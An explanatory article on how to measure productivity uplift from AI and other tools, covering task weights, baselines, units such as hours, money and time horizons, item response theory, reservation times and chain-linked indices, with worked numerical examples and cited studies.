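# Measuring the Uplift from AI Tools When Speedups Differ Between Tasks

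## What tool uplift is and why one figure is hard to give

Tool uplift is the factor by which a tool raises a person's performance over a whole set of tasks. A person with an uplift of 2 does the same work in half the time. Most recent writing on uplift concerns AI tools, especially language-model assistants that write software, but the idea applies to any tool, including a slide rule or a spreadsheet. Economists use uplift to forecast growth, and AI developers use it to judge how much their current models speed up work on the next ones.

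A task is a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as writing a report or fixing a bug. The speedup on a task is the time it takes without the tool divided by the time it takes with it, so a task that shrinks from four hours to one has a speedup of 4. Some studies instead publish the share of time saved. A saving of 80% is a speedup of 5, but 90% is 10 and 95% is 20, so a small error in a high savings figure becomes a large error in the speedup.

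Measuring speed "without the tool" requires a baseline, which is the person, tools and conditions that the tool's users are compared with. A tax adviser's speedup from a language model will differ from a student's, and both will probably be smaller when measured against last year's model than against pen and paper. The task distribution is the set of tasks included in the figure and how much of each there is. A task's weight is its share in the overall figure.

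Weights are easy to get wrong because the tool itself changes how long tasks take. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A researcher spends four hours coding with an AI agent, at a speedup of 4, and four hours in meetings, at a speedup of 1. The coding would have taken 16 hours without the agent, so the researcher has done 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an uplift of 2.5. If the same half-and-half split instead described the researcher's day before using the agent, the agent would cut the coding from four hours to one. The eight hours of work would then take five, an uplift of 1.6.

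Speedups in real use differ from task to task by much more than that. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional alone and how long it took with the model. The estimated time saving was 20% for checking diagnostic images, a speedup of 1.25, and about 95% for compiling information from reports, a speedup of about 20. The estimates leave out time people spent checking or fixing the output outside the chat, so they probably run high. This alone seems unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap.

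### A benchmark for people with tools

In June 2025, two users of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, ran into the problem while discussing how to measure progress. One of them, Arepo, had noticed that AI benchmarks (the standard sets of test problems developers use to score their models) go back only a couple of years. In *Arepo's Quick takes* (2024), a thread of short notes begun the previous September, Arepo suggested scoring the "ability of a human in conjunction with the best technology available at time t". The series starts with a human without tools and adds one technology at a time, keeping the earlier ones: pen and paper, log tables, a calculator, a computer with the programming language C, Python, machine learning libraries, and GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model.

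The measure appeals to forecasters because it gives them a much longer record from which to extend a trend. Arepo also thought it would still work if people one day added nothing to what an AI system does alone, because the pair's score would then equal the system's.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied the next day that the difficulty was finding a common scale. He compared a person who has a computer and C with a person who has only log tables. The first, he wrote, multiplies numbers a billion times faster but writes a novel less than twice as fast. These were round figures for illustration, but the billion is plausible. Multiplying with log tables takes two look-ups, an addition and a third look-up, perhaps a minute in all, while a modern processor does a billion or more multiplications in a second. For a single multiplication the gain is far smaller, because the person still has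 to type in the numbers. The speedup therefore depends on how much multiplication there is to do.

Kwa concluded from this that the benchmark's tasks must be broad enough to capture the abilities one cares about, that a baseline score must be measurable at a low level of technology, and that the possible scores must cover a wide range. Kwa thought these requirements together would make the benchmark extremely difficult to construct.

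A benchmark needs a broad range of tasks because one made up only of multiplication would show a billionfold gain from computers, while one made up only of novel-writing would show hardly any, and both would be accurate for their own tasks. Combining the two makes the result less arbitrary only if somebody can say how many multiplications should count as equal to one novel. Counting tasks is also difficult because, as METR (2026) observed in a May note on how people reallocate their time, there is no canonical economic way to divide work into tasks, so debugging a program may be one task or forty.

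The low-technology baseline can't be used for many of the tasks people now want to measure, such as debugging a web server, because they can't be done without modern technology. Even a baseline of recent tools without AI is becoming hard to measure. In August 2025 METR began an experiment to see how AI was changing software developers' productivity. In February METR (2026) reported that the data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because many more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thinks their absence probably lowers its estimate of the speedup, which makes sense if the developers who refuse are the ones who gain most.

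A test with a wide range of scores can measure both a person working without AI tools and one working with the best tools. A suite with a fixed set of problems stops measuring the top of that range well as AI tools improve. The newsletter Understanding AI described this happening to METR's own suite when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest problems, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

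Kwa's objection is strong because the demands conflict. A page of ten-digit multiplications has a baseline from any century, but a computer finishes it at once, so every later tool gets the same score. A harder job, such as building a basic JavaScript interpreter, separates good tools from better ones but has no pen-and-paper score. A later proposal in Arepo's spirit, *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, uses that job as its example and estimates that it would take a person 80 hours without AI. It proposes timing people who have the latest AI on such tasks and expressing the results in "2022-unassisted-engineer hours". This scale goes back only to 2022, but the same conflict already affects it. Fresh baselines are hard to get because people will not work without AI. According to the post, METR's old human timings are stale, because the tasks no longer reflect important work, and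 saturated, because AI can do the tasks alone.

Arepo agreed with Kwa and answered that modern AI benchmarks have much the same defect. A person with a current Claude model might write code 100 times faster than without it, but probably chooses a friend's birthday present less than twice as fast. Ideally, Arepo wrote, one would "integrate over... something to do with the set of all tasks", but it was hard to say what that something would be, let alone how to integrate it. Integrating here means adding up the gains over all tasks, counting each by its weight. This requires a rule for setting the weights, and nobody has an agreed one for all possible tasks. Arepo's comparison is a fair criticism of any benchmark that claims to measure general ability, but it doesn't defend the original proposal, which needs the same rule.

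### One person's week

The usual solution is to measure uplift only over the tasks that particular people do in a particular period. For example, suppose a person works a 40-hour week without the tool, divided among four kinds of task, and the tool helps much more with some than with others.

| Task | Hours without the tool | Speedup | Hours with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 1,000 | 0.004 |
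| Coding | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Writing | 12 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Meetings | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Whole week | 40 | | 20.004 |

The same work now takes 20.004 hours, and 40 divided by 20.004 is 2.00 to two decimal places. This ratio of total times is what Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call uplift on old tasks, "old" because the person did these tasks before the tool existed:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j \, x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j \, x^0_j}$$

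Here $x^0_j$ is how many times the person did task $j$ before having the tool, $t^0_j$ is the time each one takes without it, and $t^1_j$ is the time with it. The same quantities $x^0_j$ appear in the numerator and denominator, so the formula compares the time the same work takes with and without the tool. The result does not depend on what the person does with the 20 free hours.

One can get the same answer from weights. Arithmetic has 10% of the old hours, coding 40%, writing 30% and meetings 20%. Divide each share by its speedup and add the results:

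$$\frac{0.1}{1000} + \frac{0.4}{4} + \frac{0.3}{1.5} + \frac{0.2}{1} = 0.5001$$

The week takes 50.01% of its former time, so the average speedup is again 2.00. Other ways of averaging the same four speedups give quite different answers, some above 100.

If the tool instead sped up arithmetic by a factor of a billion, Kwa's figure, and nothing else changed, the week's arithmetic would take about 14 millionths of a second instead of about 14 seconds. The uplift would still be 2.00, because arithmetic took only four hours a week without a tool and the first tool already saved nearly all of them. Even a speedup of 10 on arithmetic would give an uplift of 1.96. Doubling the speedup on writing, from 1.5 to 3, is a much smaller technical improvement, but it would save another four hours a week and raise the uplift to 2.50.

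The speedups alone do not determine the uplift either. If the same person had used the same tool but spent 16 hours on arithmetic and four on coding, the reverse of the table, the week would now take 17.016 hours and the uplift would be 2.35.

Log tables seem to have had an effect of this sort on astronomers. Pierre-Simon Laplace credited logarithms with cutting many months of labour to a few days and thereby doubling the astronomer's life. That implies a speedup of perhaps thirty on the calculations and an uplift of 2 overall. Laplace was praising logarithms and had measured neither number, but the two are compatible if calculation took up about half of an astronomer's working time.

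Kwa (2026) returned to the question with real figures a year after the forum exchange. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This doesn't imply an eightfold increase in research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Assuming that coding took up half of working time before AI, Kwa estimated the uplift from coding agents at around 2.5. Some colleagues at METR disagree with this estimate.

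The table for the invented week gives every entry, but for real people someone has to find each one, and the choices come in a natural order. The first are a unit of comparison, which may be hours, output or the value of the output, and a baseline, which defines "without the tool". Then someone has to measure or estimate the speedup on each task and choose how to average speedups that may range from 1 to 1,000. The figure also has to allow for changes in the person's week, since people do more of the tasks that the tool makes faster. The last choice is of tasks and weights. Records of real work can supply them for a particular group of people, but a figure for the tool in general needs weights over everything a person might do, and Arepo and Kwa stopped at that problem.

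## Choosing the unit of comparison

Two simple ways to compare people who have different tools are to give them the same job and compare their times, and to give them the same time and compare what they produce. In a July catalogue of ability measures, METR (2026) gets both comparisons from one kind of graph, which plots the score reached against the time or money spent. METR draws one curve for a person and one for an AI agent, and says the same measures can rate a person working with an agent.

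### Hours and output

Call the quality a person reaches after $x$ hours $s^0(x)$ without the tool and $s^1(x)$ with it. Reading the curves the other way gives the hours needed to reach a chosen quality $q$, and the speedup at that quality is

$$\text{speedup}(q) = \frac{(s^0)^{-1}(q)}{(s^1)^{-1}(q)}$$

Suppose an adequate report takes three hours without the tool and half an hour with it, while an excellent one takes ten hours without it and eight with it. The speedup is 6 for the adequate report and 1.25 for the excellent one. As METR points out, the speedup is the same at every quality only if the curves of time against quality, with and without the tool, differ by a constant factor in time. A speedup therefore means little unless its publisher states the standard of work and someone checks that both versions met it.

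Hours have a natural zero, so a ratio of hours has a clear meaning, and it can range from 1 to a billion. The ratio has no finite value when people can't reach the same quality without the tool, however long they work, as with debugging a web server using pen and paper. This may become more common. METR cites evidence that newer AI models improve on older ones mainly by completing more tasks, and completing them more reliably, and less by doing the same tasks more cheaply.

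Comparing scores after a fixed time avoids the infinite ratio, since a person who can't do the task scores zero. It also captures improvements in quality, which comparing times at one fixed quality misses. But scores have a floor and a ceiling. METR reports that the UK's AI Security Institute limited how much text its agents could process in one set of tests, because without the limit the agents succeeded too often for the tests to distinguish between them. Equal increases in a score can also differ in value. METR gives the example of reliability, where going from 95% to 100% can matter much more than going from 40% to 45%. One remedy is to score a success rate $p$ as $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, so that 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and there is no ceiling.

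The length of the test matters too. On several AI research benchmarks, agents do better than people when both have little time and worse when both have a lot. Agents could therefore come out ahead in a one-hour test and behind in a one-week test.

### Money

Comparing hours leaves out the cost of the tool. If the person with the 40-hour week earns $150 an hour, the old week cost $6,000 and the same work now costs about $3,000 in wages. If the tool costs another $1,000 a week, the total cost has fallen by a factor of 1.50, and the time by a factor of 2.00. Real costs can be much larger. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, enough to pay for 16 hours of work at $150 an hour.

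To compare agents and people on one scale of money, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human buy the same improvement. With $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ as the scores that an agent and a human reach for $x$ dollars, it is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well:

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the record from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contestants, who estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours and together gained 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those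 estimates by 58% because they were lower than the contestants' own. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

For the agents, METR started six AI models from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and spent up to $10,000 on each run, including the processors for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of that gain. These sums are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR thinks people have put into the contest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that newer models, which METR did not test, could change these results.

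The result depends heavily on the price of human work. If people needed $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120. If they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400, which is 120 times as large. At the low price, human progress overtakes the agent before the agent has found its main improvements. At the high price, people need far longer to match the agent's final gain. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, partly because contestants borrowed ideas from published research. If so, the published horizons are too low.

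The expenditure horizon suits problems with one number to improve and fairly steady progress. Once agents beat people at every budget, the agent and human curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined, but the ratio of costs at a fixed score can still be used. The horizon measures only an agent working alone. METR also sketched a curve for a person assisted by an agent, but estimating it properly would take an experiment that compares people working with and without AI.

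### A fitted ability scale

Another approach is to infer ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, places people and test questions (the "items") on one scale. In the simplest version, the probability that person $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's ability and $b_j$ the item's difficulty. When the two are equal the person has a 50% chance, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the answers. People need not answer the same questions, provided the sets overlap, which makes the method attractive for Arepo's long series of tools. In principle a person with log tables could take easy items and a person with a computer hard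 ones, with others in between to link them.

The formula also corrects for the fact that the same gain in ability changes raw scores by different amounts, depending on how hard the items are. Suppose a tool adds one unit to someone's ability. Their chance of getting an item right rises from 50% to 73% on one item, from 5% to 12% on a much harder one, and from 95% to 98% on a much easier one.

More elaborate versions add a number for how sharply each item separates strong from weak candidates and another for the chance of a lucky guess. Taschetto and Fileto scored language models with such a version, using the Brazilian education authority's own parameter values for its national school-leaving exam.

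*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) applied item response theory to data on 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. The model gives each person two abilities, $\theta$ for working alone and $\kappa$ for working with AI, while allowing for the difficulty of the problems. In the simplest case, $\kappa$ would replace $\theta$ in the formula whenever the person has the AI, and $\kappa - \theta$ would be the tool's effect on that person.

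Riedl and Weidmann found that working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, raised performance by 29 percentage points, and working with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, raised it by 23. People with high ability did best overall, but those with low ability gained most. Part of any such pattern in raw scores comes from the ceiling, since someone who already gets 90% right can gain at most 10 points, so estimates that account for difficulty and ability are useful. Performing well alone and performing well with AI were distinct abilities. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but no better alone.

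According to a blog post on the study, *Your smartest employees might be your worst AI collaborators* (2025), GPT-4o scored 71% by itself and Llama scored 39%. The 32-point gap shrank to six points when people used the models. At least on these problems, testing the two models alone would have greatly overstated how much the choice of tool mattered.

An ability scale has an arbitrary zero, so an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1, and a gain in ability doesn't translate directly into an uplift factor. The scale also doesn't remove the ceiling, because if someone answers every item correctly, the data don't put an upper limit on that person's ability. A Bayesian model like Riedl and Weidmann's still gives a finite estimate, but only because it starts from an assumed distribution of abilities.

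### Time horizons

METR's time horizon gives the ability scale a more familiar unit, human working time. METR times people on a set of tasks, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes people time $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the item response formula with $\ln h$ as the ability, $\ln t$ as the difficulty and a slope added. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5.

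METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where the work needed judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), when METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

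A time horizon measures the ability of an AI working alone, not of a person using a tool. In a January note, METR (2026) described it as the amount of human labour an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. This is different from how long the AI works, and METR added that AIs are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve.

An AI's horizon isn't enough to calculate the speedup it provides. Suppose an AI with a four-hour horizon succeeds at half of the four-hour coding jobs a person gives it. The person spends half an hour per job instructing the AI and checking the result, and does the job by hand if the AI fails. Half the jobs then take half an hour and the other half take four and a half hours, for an average of 2.5 hours and a speedup of 1.6. If instructing and checking the same AI takes two hours, the average is four hours and there is no speedup.

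The horizon also leaves out the cost of running the AI. The philosopher Toby Ord warned that the trend could mislead if costs grow faster than horizons, because part of the progress would then come from higher spending on computing. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the human cost, and that this share has not risen. If so, cost is not yet a reason to doubt the trend.

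### How the tasks set the scale

Critics of the time horizon mostly object to its tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that the tasks are scored automatically, that none involves working with other agents, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, even unintentionally. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar.

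METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* concedes that most jobs are messier than its tasks, and that its human times are closer to those of a newcomer than of a professional who knows the project. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

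Multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

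Records of real work show how much the choice of tasks can matter. OpenAI found that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of the research tasks it thought would take people two to four hours, which is far less than a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the tasks AI manages inside OpenAI. Naam also reports that an expert can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so much of the gap may come from whose speed was used. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave the estimates about three times as long.

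A better statistical fit would not settle which tasks belong in the test. Suppose a person with an ability of 0 takes a test on which every item has a difficulty of 0. Without a tool, the person gets half the items right. With a tool that adds 4 units of ability on arithmetic and 0.4 on writing, the person gets 98% of the arithmetic items and 60% of the writing items right. If we fit a single ability to all the answers, the estimated gain depends on the mix of arithmetic and writing items.

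| Items in the test | Share correct with the tool | Fitted gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
| 90 arithmetic, 10 writing | 94% | 2.8 |
| 50 arithmetic, 50 writing | 79% | 1.3 |
| 10 arithmetic, 90 writing | 64% | 0.6 |

The person and the tool are the same in every row. In the simplest model, the fitted ability depends only on the number of correct answers, so whoever chooses the items also chooses the weights. Letting items differ in how sharply they separate candidates doesn't help much, because the fit then gives most weight to items that agree with the rest of the test, which tend to be the most numerous kind. The same problem affects the index of benchmark scores that METR used to judge that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports this figure.

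An analyst can estimate several abilities instead of a single overall one. Taschetto and Fileto did this for four subjects and found that models with similar overall accuracy could differ by more than a standard deviation within a subject. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues analysed over 300,000 answers to quiz questions from 155 people and about 70 AI systems, and found that their strengths differed by subject and by type of reasoning. Separate estimates show these differences, but anyone who wants one figure for a tool must still decide how much weight to give each ability.

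## Choosing the baseline

Timing people who have a tool is fairly easy, but the time without it depends on what they would use instead, which might be pen and paper, ordinary software without AI, or an earlier AI model. Suppose a firm's accounts take a bookkeeper 100 hours on paper, 10 with a spreadsheet, 4 with last year's AI model and 2 with this year's. This year's model is then 50 times as fast as paper, 5 times as fast as the spreadsheet and twice as fast as last year's model. The speedup over paper includes the gain from the spreadsheet, which accounts for most of the time saved. An employer deciding whether to buy AI at all needs the speedup over the spreadsheet, while Arepo's historical benchmark requires figures like the speedup over paper.

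### Light and arithmetic

The best examples of a low-technology baseline come from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), he traced the price of artificial light back to Babylonian times, focusing on the last two centuries. He estimated how efficiently people produced light in each period, which let him track the price of the light itself instead of the prices of lamps and fuel.

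Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2026) gives Nordhaus's series from 100,000 BCE to 1992. A lumen is a unit of light. An old 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens, so it produces 1,000 lumen-hours in about an hour and a quarter. Dividing the cost of that much light by the hourly wage gives the hours of work needed to buy it, which can be compared across periods with different currencies.

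Nordhaus found that traditional price indices had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. If a traditional index showed the price tripling, the true price would have fallen to between 1/300 and 1/530 of its old level. An index that follows the price of candles and then the price of bulbs can miss the gain from switching, which accounts for much of the improvement.

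In the 1996 version of the study, Nordhaus explained that he chose a single service, light, because people bought it at the start of the nineteenth century and still do. Most of what people consume today includes things that nobody produced then, so there are no old prices to compare.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, built a similar series for calculation, using 253 devices. He set the speed of a person calculating by hand to 1, which roughly means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying two in 80. Some of his evidence on hand calculation came from Burroughs, which sold adding machines and so had a reason to exaggerate their advantage. Burroughs reported in 1909 that a clerk who took nine minutes to list and add figures by hand could do the same work in a minute and a half with its machine, a speedup of 6. Nordhaus also used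 another researcher's estimates and ran his own tests.

From 1850 to 2006, the speed of computing rose by a factor of about 2 trillion. The inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion, and its cost in hours of work fell by a factor of 73 trillion. The two cost figures differ because wages rose faster than prices. So even with one baseline and one kind of output, the choice of unit changes the measured gain by a factor of about 36.

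Until the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person working by hand. Nordhaus dates the start of much faster growth to about 1944. A series starting with 1950s mainframes would have missed this change, so a forecaster has good reason to want a very old baseline.

Both series work because each tracks a single output that people can measure in the same way in every period. A lumen-hour from a candle is much the same service as a lumen-hour from a bulb, and a correct sum is the same however someone gets it. The gains are also so large that a poor baseline does little harm. Estimates of how well the early machines performed differ by as much as a factor of three, which hardly matters beside a gain of 2 trillion times. In an AI study that finds an uplift of 2, an error that size could hide a slowdown.

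Neither series measures a person's uplift, which barely changes with further speedup on arithmetic once that speedup is large. A series for novel-writing, Kwa's other example, would need a unit of output that is comparable between 1850 and now.

### People out of practice

A baseline without the tool also needs people who are good at working without it. Nordhaus tried to use a variant of the arithmometer, a nineteenth-century calculating machine that insurance companies had used for heavy computation, and gave up after an hour without completing a single addition. Had he used his own performance as the baseline, he would have measured an infinite speedup from the arithmometer to a pocket calculator.

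Nordhaus had similar trouble with the abacus, because few people in most countries still use one. He used an account of a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a Japanese abacus champion and the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers and the calculator operator took 120, so the calculator's speedup relative to the champion was 0.63. Nordhaus estimated that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand, but that a user at the lowest licensed grade was only about 10% faster, based on the requirements of Japanese licensing exams. The abacus baseline can therefore vary by a factor of about four, depending on the user.

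Some evidence suggests that people can get worse at working without AI very quickly. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* describes an experiment in which people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, and then the researchers removed it without warning. On the last three problems, this group got fewer right than a control group that never had the AI, and skipped almost twice as many. A second experiment, which first tested everyone on simple fractions, also found fewer correct answers after the AI was gone, though the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers did badly, and those who had ignored it did best.

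These were short sessions of school arithmetic with no penalty for wrong answers, so lost motivation may explain part of the effect. Professionals may respond differently. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, the economist David Autor and six Google researchers ran a three-month study of 133 patent lawyers, 91 of whom completed it. Access to an AI drafting assistant improved the lawyers' drafts. When they later reviewed an application without AI, lawyers with at least seven years' experience did better than those who had not had the assistant, while junior lawyers showed no gain on average. Using AI may therefore leave the baseline lower, higher or unchanged, depending on who uses it and how.

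Suppose a report takes three hours with AI and would take a practised writer six without it, a speedup of 2. If the writer has relied on AI for a year and now needs nine hours without it, the speedup becomes 3, although the AI hasn't improved. A speedup of 3 is a fair estimate for a company that wants to know what it would lose if the AI stopped working tomorrow. But it overestimates how much AI has added to the economy, because without AI the writer would have stayed in practice.

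### Tasks that were impossible before

Debugging a web server is impossible with pen and paper, so the speedup over that baseline is infinite. Uplift on old tasks leaves this task out because nobody did it before ($x^0_j = 0$), so it doesn't count the benefit of making the task possible. Uplift on new tasks, the same ratio for the tasks people choose once they have the tool, includes this task and is therefore infinite.

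Economists have the same difficulty with new goods. A price index can compare this year's television prices with last year's, but there were no televisions to price in 1800. Economists usually treat the good as if it had been on sale before it existed, at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. This assumption is consistent with nobody having bought the good, and it gives the index a finite price to compare with today's. Nordhaus wrote that an ideal index of computing, covering tasks from addition to DNA sequencing, would use reservation prices for activities that people did not yet carry out.

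For uplift, the equivalent of a reservation price is a reservation time, which is how long a task would have to take for the person to decide it wasn't worth doing. Suppose the person in the invented week finishes the old work in 20.004 hours and spends four of the free hours on a job that was impossible before, for a total of 24.004 hours. If the person would have given up on the new job at 10 hours, the whole set counts as 50 hours without the tool, and the uplift on new tasks is 2.08. If the person would have given up only at 20 hours, the set counts as 60 hours and the uplift is 2.50.

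The reservation time is hard to find because, by definition, nobody does the task when it takes that long. One method is to observe how often people do a task when it takes different amounts of time, and extrapolate. Suppose someone does a task eight times a week when it takes an hour and six times when it takes two. If the number falls along a straight line, it reaches zero at five hours. If it instead falls by a quarter every time the duration doubles, it never reaches zero and the reservation time is infinite again. Both curves fit the two observations exactly, so the estimate depends on which curve is assumed.

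The other method is to ask people how much they value their AI tools. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked respondents how much they would hypothetically accept to give up their tools and how much they actually spent on them. Spending gives a rough lower limit on value, since people seldom pay more for a tool than they think it's worth. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount.

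If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, then six people with agents must be worth at least as much as ten without, which implies an uplift of about 1.7. This assumes that output is proportional to headcount. If the last four people contribute less than the first four, the implied uplift is smaller. The question is also about losing the agents suddenly, so the answers describe people who are out of practice at working without them. A reservation price depends on what people think a task is worth, so it partly measures value rather than speed.

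### An earlier model as the baseline

Fewer tasks are impossible with ordinary software than with pen and paper, even without AI. For example, programmers debugged web servers before language models existed. Ordinary software without AI is also the natural baseline for measuring what AI adds. But this baseline is becoming difficult to define, because search engines and code editors now have AI built in, and difficult to test, because many developers refuse to work without AI.

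An earlier AI model is much easier to use as a baseline than no AI. People who won't work without AI may still agree to work with last year's model, and they are probably not badly out of practice with it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this method. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which is a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speedup of about 1.8 (8 / 4.4).

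Because people were assigned to models at random, those who got Fable 5 should not have been better researchers on average. Giving everyone the same task prevents them from choosing work that suits their model. Using the older model's eight-hour result as the target also keeps the ratio finite, provided that the people with the newer model reach it.

The 1.8 applies to one level of performance on one task, so it can't measure the uplift for research as a whole, and an easier or harder target could give a different ratio. It also leaves out what Fable 5's users achieved in their remaining 3.6 hours. METR counted only active human work, not the cost of the models or any time they spent running while the person did something else. A faster script is also easy to score, and agents tend to do better on such work than on work that needs judgment. METR published the result as a research note, which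 gets less review than its research posts, and described the study as a pilot of a method.

An earlier-model baseline also doesn't measure the uplift over having no AI. If the same researchers would reach the target twice as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, then Fable 5, which makes them 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 does, would make them 3.6 times as fast as with no AI. We can multiply the two speedups because both comparisons use the same task and target. In practice, nobody can keep the same task for long, since each new model makes some tasks trivial and others worth trying.

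### Chain-linking

Chain-linking means comparing each tool with the one before it and multiplying the results. Statistical offices use it for price indices because it lets them update the list of goods as people's purchases change. For AI tools, it would avoid asking anyone to work with a very old baseline. However, the multiplied result can drift away from the true value even if every link is measured correctly.

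Suppose tasks X and Y each take 10 hours without AI. The first tool cuts X to one hour and leaves Y at 10. The second tool cuts Y to one hour as well. People do more of X while it takes less time than Y, and return to their old mix once both take one hour.

| | No AI | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours for each X | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours for each Y | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Tasks people do | one X, one Y | ten X, one Y | one X, one Y |

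Both tasks end up 10 times as fast as they were at the start, so comparing the second tool directly with no AI gives an uplift of 10, whatever the mix of tasks. Chaining the two links requires choosing a mix for each. If each link uses the mix people had at its start, the first tool cuts the time for one X and one Y from 20 hours to 11, an uplift of 1.82. The second tool cuts the time for ten X and one Y from 20 hours to 11, which is also an uplift of 1.82, so the chained uplift is 3.3.

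Using the task mix at the end of each link, the first tool cuts the time for ten X tasks and one Y task from 110 hours to 20, an uplift of 5.5. The second tool cuts the time for one X task and one Y task from 11 hours to two, also an uplift of 5.5. The product is about 30.

| Mix used for each link | First link | Second link | Chained uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.82 | 1.82 | 3.3 |
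| At the end | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The starting mix gives too low a figure because people have not yet moved towards the task that is about to get faster. In the first link, X takes up only half of the 20 hours in the starting mix, but 100 of the 110 hours in the ending mix, when people have already moved. The geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) is 3.16 for each link and exactly 10 for the chain.

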